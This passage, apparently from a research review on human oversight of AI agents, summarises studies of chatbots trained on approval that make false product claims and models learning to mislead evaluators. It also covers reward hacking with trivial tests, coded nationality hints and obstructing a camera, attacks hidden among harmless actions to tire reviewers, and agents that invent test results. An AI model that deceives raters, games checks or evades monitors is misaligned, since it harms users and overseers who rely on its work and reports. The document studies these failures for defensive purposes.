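Just after deciding, participants were about equally happy with both chatbots. Their ratings of the two differed only once they knew what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, a high early rating tended to go with a high score. Liang and colleagues found no significant link between early ratings and scores for the other chatbot.

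People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average by refusing to buy anything. The mean and standard deviation of their scores imply that about half of them bought a product that failed the requirement. The same calculation gives between 6% and 15% for the other chatbot. The regret rate was higher than these estimates in both groups, so some people apparently returned products that met the requirement. Regret alone is therefore a rough test of whether a purchase was a mistake.

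The evidence that the average was really below 0, the score for refusing, is weaker than the evidence that the two chatbots differed. Each chatbot had 100 customers, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.87, so the average of −0.16 has a standard error of about 0.09 and is a little less than two standard errors below 0. The gap of 0.59 between the chatbots is more than five standard errors.

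In simulations the harm was much larger. After training on immediate feedback, Llama-2-7B, an older model, mostly received the top rating from simulated customers, but their average utility was −0.71, compared with +0.18 after training on simulated outcomes. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Liang and colleagues saw the same pattern when the chatbot recommended restaurants or online courses. The study with people did not test the chatbot as it was before training, so the evidence that training made it worse comes from these simulations.

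An approver with correct beliefs about the chatbot's habits could not have averaged less than 0, because she would have discounted its claims or bought nothing. The participants knew nothing about its training.

### Foresight and hindsight as judged and informed value

Liang and colleagues' theory distinguishes two values of a conversation. The foresight value is the utility the person expects at the end of the conversation, given her beliefs at that point, so it is the judged value of whatever she decides to do. The hindsight value applies the same preferences to the consequences that an AI model, called a world model, predicts. If the world model has the relevant facts and probabilities right, the hindsight value is the informed value.

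Luck has almost no effect on scores in the shopping task, because a television either has 8K resolution or does not. A purchase that scores −1 is therefore a misjudgement rather than a good bet that failed, so the scores measure informed value as well as realised value.

A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the customer believes. In one scenario, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution but none had it, so the customer should have bought nothing. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K, while the one trained on simulated outcomes reported that none did.

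This works even if the world model is inaccurate, as long as its mistakes are independent of what the chatbot tells the customer, because then the chatbot cannot earn a better rating by making those mistakes worse. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own much smaller model, the utility after training was +0.12 instead of +0.18.

Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if feedback covers only the first N steps after a conversation, what it leaves out can distort the comparison between two chatbots by at most

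γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards that a single step can bring. Suppose that each month counts 90% as much as the last and is worth between −1 and 1. The largest possible difference between two chatbots is then 20. Feedback after 10 months could still be off by up to 6.3, and after 50 months by only 0.09. The marketing consents that nobody misses for a year after the database move are the kind of consequence that short hindsight leaves out.

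Hindsight failed for a different reason in another case. A customer who could not see prices needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model qualified. The customer bought it, for a score of 770/950 = 0.81. The training feedback described only the product the customer had bought, so a satisfied buyer would never have learned about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues report this as a shortcoming of partial hindsight. A veto has the same weakness, because an approver cannot compare a plan with a better one that the drafter never mentioned.

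### How far the result carries

Both chatbots are small, and stronger models would behave differently. They might read the product list more accurately, or they might give false answers more convincingly.

Each chatbot had generated its replies in advance, so a suspicious participant could not ask it to double-check or quote the specification. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes' work and did not spend their own money. A head of operations with the firm's records at stake would take more care. But she would be checking a plan with many consequences instead of one feature, and she would not find out right away whether she had been right.

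The preferences used in training came from a simulated judge, not from people. Liang and colleagues checked the judge against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. It preferred the same shop as the majority every time, and its decisions to buy or leave matched theirs 95% of the time. This is reassuring for simple shopping decisions, but we learn little from it about how well such a judge would stand in for someone reading a technical plan.

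*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a study of people using language models in their daily lives, gives *RLHS* some support. It found that people's immediate ratings often did not match their later reflections. Many revised their ratings after acting on the advice, especially for accuracy and relevance. The study suggests that immediate feedback may overstate how good a model is by rewarding fluency, which is easy to notice at once. However, the revised ratings would still miss any consequence that people never noticed.

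### An earlier study and its re-examination

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

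| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate after training than before. When the reward was based on ratings of similar arguments, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training. Each question had only two options, so guessing at random would have given an error rate of about 50%.

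Wen and colleagues rewarded an AI for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, the AI's programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote for them. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds on average compared with 540.

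Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found flaws in the code that weaken this as evidence that standard training produces misleading models. In the question task, the program cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model did not have the information it needed to answer. The reward model, which stood in for human raters during training, was not given the passage. Neither could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, so the model could improve its score only by sounding more plausible.

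Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general preferences as the reward, a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the full passages for both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer earned a higher reward while getting worse at the task. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise while accuracy fell. The shortened passages alone were therefore not enough to reproduce the original result.

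They did not rerun the study with people or test the reward based on ratings of similar arguments. They found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short, but they did not retrain the model. They report that Wen and colleagues defended limiting what the reward model saw, arguing that this was realistic because human evaluators also work with limited information. That may be true of some raters, but Wen and colleagues had presented the effect as a product of ordinary training, and the rerun gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce as large an effect.

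Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from their users, which they distinguish from feedback from paid annotators. Liang and colleagues' simulated customer is closer to a user than to a paid annotator. Like the reward model in the question task, the customer could not check the facts before rating the chatbot, but the shopping chatbot had all the facts and could have told the truth.

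### Approval by foresight

Liang and colleagues want raters to judge advice after seeing its results, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, want the overseer to judge each action before seeing its results. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way that its designers would not want if they understood it. An agent can sometimes do this with a single action, such as telling a user what he wants to hear. A multi-step hack combines several actions and can be much harder to spot, because each action may look harmless.

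Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the total reward from that point on. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts each action to raise only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward for the action and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for what comes later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but its foresight has to come from the overseer. It gains nothing in training from a later reward that the overseer did not expect.

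Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they covered little, and for a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same feedback, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on thorough tests the researchers had held back.

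In another setting, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

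The monitor may not have caused the coded hints. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the model trained in the ordinary way still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The last setting was a toy grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. An agent that planned several steps ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block so that it could push both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped.

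### Where foresight stops protecting

MONA can prevent hacks that the overseer would not notice. In the loan task, nobody has to work out what the tone of a summary means, because the agent gains nothing from a hint that helps it only later. But MONA depends on the overseer recognising a good action in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, for example by making a human rater believe the action will turn out well.

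This gap matters a great deal for approval-only oversight, because writing a plan and submitting it can be a single step. Suppose a firm trained its assistant with MONA, using the head of operations' approval as the reward. The assistant would have no reason to make an early export look tidy so that a later check would pass. But it would still be rewarded for a plan that left out the marketing consents if she preferred the shorter plan. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve this kind of sycophancy.

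They advise designers to make each step no larger than what the overseer can evaluate accurately. The firm could split the database move into an export, a comparison and the closing of the old account, and have her approve each separately. Each decision would be easier, but she would have more of them, and people who must approve many steps may stop reading them closely.

An overseer may also get help predicting an action's results by commissioning research or setting up a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. But this can reintroduce the hack. Traders might notice the hints in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the score depends on nationality. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

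Finally, MONA limits what an agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have been very unlikely to approve it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for AI systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought people could still monitor and correct.

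### What each kind of feedback gives up

The two approaches conflict most directly over feedback from simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of it in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model decide each loan from the new summary and using the result as the overseer's approval. The model went back to hinting at nationality, this time through a tone that swayed the fixed copy. The researchers present this as an example of how hindsight feedback can fail, and argue that it would be safer to give future systems foresight feedback and deal with single-step hacks in other ways.

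The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Liang and colleagues' shop, the outcome covered almost everything the customer wanted, so rewarding it encouraged honest answers. In the loan task, using nationality improved the measured outcome, though the designers had forbidden it. Learning from outcomes corrects a rater's mistaken predictions, but also teaches the assistant to exploit anything the outcome measure gets wrong or omits.

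Both drawbacks appear in the records case. If the head of operations rates plans by foresight and estimates the risk of losing the records at 1% when it is actually 5%, the assistant learns to propose the direct move, although refusing would be better. Rating the plans by their outcomes would eventually reveal the mistake, since one move in twenty would cost the firm 400.

But this works only if the firm notices the losses. If it noticed just two in five, it would record an average of 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 400 = +1.8 and conclude that the moves were better than refusing. An assistant trained on those records would earn even more reward if its plans made losses harder to notice, whether or not it represented this as a goal. Foresight ratings would give it no such reward for tampering with later checks, as long as she judged each step without seeing the results.

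With simulated outcomes, no one has to wait for real losses or suffer the damage. However, a simulation produces losses only as often as its world model predicts them. If the approver wrongly believes the risk is 1% and the world model also puts it at 1%, seeing the simulated outcomes will reinforce her mistake.

Designers can combine the two to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce the approval signal, from an overseer who predicts whether an action would help with her own plan to one who waits for the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect the agent to score higher and the protection to weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the camera result and built several learned approval signals, as a first step towards measuring how quickly the protection weakens.

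*Learning through Discernment* (2026), on a small model that learns from its users' reactions while it works, suggests choosing between the signals case by case. It recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. It also points to later events, such as a returned item or a cancelled booking, as evidence of what the user could not see at the time, although these arrive late and have their own biases. Under these rules, the head of operations' approval could teach the assistant which fees she finds acceptable, because she can see them in the plan. The assistant would have to learn about the risk of losing records from completed moves.

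## Experiments on whether reviewers find hidden defects

The head of operations can miss a fault in a plan because she does not look, because she looks in the wrong place, or because she sees it without recognizing it as a fault. Her signature is the same in each case, but the remedy differs. In several experiments, researchers asked people to review AI work that contained a known fault. The results give a rough idea of how often people catch such faults and why they miss them.

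### Code that passes its checks

The experiment that tracked its reviewers most closely used code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent whose first draft the researchers controlled. In two tasks the draft was correct. In two it had an obvious fault, which made automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning a fault that passes the checks available to the reviewer.

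Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent. They could hand over a task only once the checks passed. The researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

One attempt left no usable record, so the results cover 71 silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. The rate depended heavily on the task. One program added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 participants (75%) fixed it. Another merged overlapping class bookings in the same room, but it also merged classes when one began just as the other ended, and only 1 of 12 (8%) fixed it. Fix rates on the other four tasks were between 25% and 50%.

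Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did about each defect from their messages to the agent, their test runs and their edits.

| Stage | Defects that got this far | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty code passed the required checks | 71 | 6: the participant checked nothing else |
| The participant checked something more | 65 | 23: only general checks |
| The check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5: the risk was a different one |
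| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5: the participant misread the evidence |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 4: the repair failed |
| The participant fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code, which brings the total to 28.

Of the 43 defects that survived, 6 were missed because the participant did not look beyond the required checks. In 28 cases the participant looked in the wrong place. Most of these participants had rerun the example in the task description or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither step was likely to expose the fault. In 5 cases the participant had the evidence on the screen but did not understand it. In the last 4 the participant saw the fault but failed to repair it. A reviewer with only a veto could have refused those 4 without repairing them, which would have raised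 the catch rate to 32 of 71, or 45%.

These groups overlap more than the counts suggest. Someone who only reruns the supplied example may do so because they cannot think of what else might go wrong, which is close to being unable to tell. Skill mattered. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

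In the off-switch example, where half of the plans gain 10 and half lose 40, a reviewer who approves every good plan has to catch 75% of the bad ones to do as well as a reviewer who refuses everything. Participants reached that rate only in the refund task.

### Confidence, time and practice

The participants usually did not realize they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three of the six tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, but their average confidence on the silent defects barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

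Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide, but only when each rating was compared with that person's usual one. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the one they fixed.

They also spent longer on the defects they fixed, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the ones they missed. Some of the extra time went to repairing the faults they found, so the difference does not by itself show that slower review catches more. Across tasks, spending longer did not consistently go with success either. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the class bookings, where almost everyone failed, and 6.1 minutes on the refunds, where most succeeded.

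Practice seems to have helped. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to check something beyond the required tests in the second round (92% and 91%), but their checks were more often relevant to the task (50% and 63%), and they recognised the defect more often (31% and 54%). Adjusted for task difficulty, the improvement in recognising defects was statistically significant, but the improvement in choosing relevant checks was not. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions, but few approvers learn of their mistakes so quickly.

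A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A single success might therefore be enough to make a reviewer relax, but only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The drop is also oddly large. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed 39%, so if alertness had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen to about 39%, not 9%. Chance probably explains part of the gap, although the gap remained after an adjustment for task difficulty.

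An approver of plans might do better or worse than these programmers. The programmers could run the code to test it, which an approver can't do with a plan. Four of their six tasks also started with faulty code, which gave them more reason for suspicion than most approvers have. On the other hand, the tasks were exercises, and one participant admitted checking less because little was at stake.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

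Anthropic tested a simpler judgement. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do coding work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The research firm recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

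Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The AI classifier that checks actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

The testers most likely missed dangerous commands because they did not look at them. Professional testers could presumably recognise most clearly dangerous commands if they read them, and their skill would not have dropped by two thirds during a session, though their attention might have.

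Adding a person to the classifier would have helped little. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

Anthropic, which sells the product, published these figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers' own files were not at risk. Anthropic built the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so the commands chosen for the test probably suited it. The announcement has no figure for how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, and a reviewer who refused everything would score 100% on this test.

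Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get synthetic attacks past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, although Anthropic warns that the 7% does not describe real use. Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

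The experiment tested single commands, so it is weak evidence about plans. A survey of approval designs, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), found that a prompt with one raw command gives the user very little information, while a written plan or a display of the proposed file changes gives the most. Users also see fewer plans than commands, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands. However, danger may be harder to spot in a plan than in a command that deletes a folder.

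People do much better when the question suits them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another left the decisions to an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for each type of action ("allow", "ask" or "never").

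The group with rules did worst. Its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than the AI reviewer's. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked.

Yan's figures imply that the third group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, the AI reviewer about 54%, and people who approved each action about 60%. The gap of about six points between people and the AI reviewer is too small to mean much in groups of this size. But 60% is far higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, should have refused more than a third of them, and only had to decide whether they had asked for something. Users know best what they asked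 for, but they are much worse at judging what a line of code will do to their files.

### Plans that look right

Two studies asked people to judge plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip. The assistant wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Half of the participants could edit the plan. Half of those who could edit, and half of those who couldn't, could supervise the steps as the assistant carried them out. Nobody could veto a plan outright, but everyone said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome, which is close to the question an approver answers.

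In each of the four groups, between 75% and 97% of participants judged each good plan correctly. Between 3% and 27% did so for each plan the researchers had rated as flawed, so most people trusted them. Being able to edit the plans made no significant difference to how well people judged the flawed ones. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Editing did repair one plan for some participants. The task was to make two currency trades, and the plan put both into a single step, although the tutorial had explained that the assistant could take only one action per step. The assistant never completed both trades correctly when participants could not edit the plan, and did so about one time in nine when they could. But participants also edited the three good plans and on average made each of them worse, which an approver who can only say yes or no cannot do.

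The judgement scores should be read with care, because the researchers graded each plan against an ideal one. The credit card plan scored only 3 out of 5, yet the assistant completed the task correctly 78% of the time with no human involvement, so it was not unreasonable to trust it. The travel plan scored 5 out of 5, but the assistant usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request when carrying it out. Among participants who could neither edit nor supervise, 81% trusted this plan, which counted as the right judgement, but 94% ended up with the wrong trip. Supervising each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

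Even people who watch an agent work can miss where it departs from the plan. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of multi-step tasks, an agent's list of actions recorded a click on 4 July as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Participants who saw the agent continue after a mistake expected it to correct itself later, so they overlooked where the error began.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave participants a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Thirty people read plans for a robot that had to move balls between rooms with its two grippers, and they earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Half of the plans from the AI model, GPT-4o, were wrong. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly, or 76%, where guessing would have given 50%. If they were equally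 likely to accept a wrong plan and to reject a correct one, their 24% error rate is above the 20% at which the veto in the off-switch example stops being worth having. They made these errors even though they could see where the balls started, where they should end up, and every step in between.

In another version, participants chose which of two points in the plan the model should rewrite from, then judged the new draft. They judged an average of 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly (69%) and rated their trust in the planner at 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 in the version without rewriting. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may expect a planner to correct its mistakes when it rewrites a plan, and so read the new draft less critically.

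Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trust ratings are not quite comparable. The participants who gave the 3.85 rating had just learned whether the plan was right, and half of the plans were wrong. Those who gave the 4.45 rating had received a new draft without being told whether it was right. The study is a reason to be careful with Claude Code's "No, keep planning" option, because asking for another draft may reassure an approver without improving the plan, but it does not establish that this happens.

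Explanations had a clearer effect. Participants who read an explanation before deciding judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly, a significant improvement. But the researchers had prepared the explanations and stated in each one whether the plan was right and what was wrong with it, so participants didn't have to find the faults themselves. Even so, they got about one judgement in eight wrong.

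### When more requests mean less protection

If reviewers tire, asking them to approve more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026) argues this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulation with a formula in place of human reviewers. In the formula, reliability stays perfect for a certain number of reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

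Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately difficult. An AI model, with simple rules for the clear cases, scored the risk of each action, and a guard program sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer and let the rest run. When the reviewer started to tire after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if all 125 actions were sent for review, and 42% got through if only the riskiest 64% were sent. When the reviewer started to tire after 50 reviews, 39% got through if all were sent, and 22% got through at the best setting, which sent the riskiest 72%.

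Turan describes this as a modelling result that follows from the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's testers offer some evidence that real reviewers' performance declines, but theirs started at 17%, not 100%. Fatigue alone does not produce the effect. The simulated reviewer still catches one in five dangerous actions when exhausted, so asking about more actions would always catch more if the added actions were as dangerous as the rest. Extra requests do harm when most of them concern harmless actions, because they use up attention that the few dangerous ones need.

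In a second simulation, Turan showed how an attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, an attacker who added 50 of them got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker added about 100 harmless actions.

Under the model, the number of plan approvals probably matters less than how many of them are trivial. Approving the database move in three parts would not tire the head of operations, but she might stop reading closely if she also had to approve every file the assistant opened.

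### Which mistakes more effort would cure

When reviewers miss a defect because they didn't look, more effort solves the problem almost by definition. Most of Anthropic's testers could probably have stopped the dangerous command by reading it. But people tire, and a firm can do more by cutting trivial requests than by telling people to concentrate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents handling users' files and found that in 80 the user had chosen to let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session.

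Reviewers who check the wrong things need to choose better what to check. The participants who reran the supplied example would not have learned about refunds however many times they ran it, because it did not include a refund. One participant who found a defect had noticed that the example never tested one of the requirements, and then tested that requirement.

There is some evidence that the right question can reduce people's overreliance on AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people use an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before accepting or rejecting the draft. Questions that asked them to identify the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental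 load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, although people thought them more helpful. Asking both kinds was no better than asking about assumptions alone.

When people cannot tell that something is wrong, more effort on the same material does little. In 31 of the 290 reports about files, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever its code contains. Even a user who read the prompt carefully would not see the danger unless she also opened the script and understood it.

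The head of operations has the same difficulty with the database move. A question about assumptions might lead her to notice that the plan depends on the new system being able to store everything the old one does. But she can't confirm this from the plan, so she needs an engineer or a trial export. She also can't tell from the plan whether the risk of losing the records is 1% or 5%, however often she rereads the line that mentions it.

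## Records of real approvals: coding agents, company takeovers and medicines

When researchers plant a fault in a piece of work, they know what a careful reviewer should find. Records of real approvals usually don't show this, but the people in them had their own files and money at stake, and some records cover years after the decision.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people click through prompts without reading them but look harder at plans.

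Both readings are plausible, but neither rate measures protection. Suppose users refused 30 of 1,000 prompts, and 5 were dangerous. The 30 refusals could include all 5 or none of them, and the approval rate would be 97% either way. Measuring protection requires knowing which requests were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment with 1,053 testers. Without that knowledge, the rate only sets an upper limit on how many dangerous requests users could have stopped. If 60 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, 30 refusals could have stopped at most half of them.

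The 39% is harder still to interpret, because rejecting a plan in Claude Code usually means asking for another draft. If users rejected 39% of drafts in every round and never gave up, they would read about 1.6 drafts per task and eventually approve a plan for every task. The rate would also be 39% if users read one draft per task and abandoned 39% of the tasks. Users may have rejected some plans for serious faults and others over the choice of a library or a file name.

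Reading a plan closely also helps only if the agent does what the plan describes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The paper lists this among the shortcuts that save developers time and weaken their oversight.

Many users no longer see most prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers nearly all of these rules about as permissive as allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore leaves out any actions that people had decided in advance not to review.

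### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to counting harm. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions date from May and June 2026, and the users had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model scored the harm from 0 to 10, and both figures count scores of 7 or more, where 7 means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

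These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, the two modes would be equally safe. But if the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Uneven flagging could also hide a larger difference. Anthropic does not publish the number of sessions in either group, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two modes really differ.

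Auto mode was not yet the default, so users may have kept riskier work for manual approval. Manual sessions may also have included commands that a standing rule allowed without review.

The grading also adds some doubt, because a model had to judge what the user had asked for, and Anthropic's models have made mistakes on this before. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' real sessions, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked for a PR (a proposed set of code changes) to be cleaned up, and the agent took this as permission to forcibly overwrite the shared history. A grader with the same weakness would count some unrequested harm as requested.

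Anthropic concedes in that post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The 6.3% figure is for manual approval as people practise it, and careful reviewers may do much better.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* adds 290 public reports of problems, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most come from the issue pages where users report software bugs. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

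The researchers count a failure of user review among the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of these the agent acted without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Six reports had both problems, so in 25 the uninformative prompt was the only failure of review that the researchers recorded.

Mistakes by the AI model were a contributing cause in 168 reports, and the software that runs the agent and enforces its safeguards was one in 218. Some reports have more than one cause, so the figure of 105 does not measure how often a better reviewer would have prevented the damage.

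Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the outcome is known, 40% of the losses were permanent and another 29% took substantial work to repair. Someone who approved quickly, expecting to be able to undo the result, would have been wrong in many of these cases. Where the researchers knew how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. An approver who relied on the agent's report would have missed these losses.

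In the collection, 83% of users noticed the harm at once, but this figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people do not report damage they never notice. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the user stayed unaware. The collection also does not include a count of successful sessions, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such losses are.

The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the user review the effects of an agent's commands before accepting them. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files and shows which files the agent altered or deleted, and the user then keeps or discards the changes. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and YoloFS held the changes in the other 3 for the user to reject. The user still has to recognise a bad change, but a deleted folder is easier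 to see in a list of effects than in a command. YoloFS protects only files on the user's computer, so it would not have helped in a February 2026 case in which an agent deleted a cloud database.

### A deleted course database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes losing two and a half years of his students' work while using Claude Code to move a new project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service.

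He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that keeps a list, called the state file, of all the equipment it controls. Its "destroy" command deletes everything on the list. Claude advised him to give the new website its own Terraform setup. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so the website shared a setup with the course platform.

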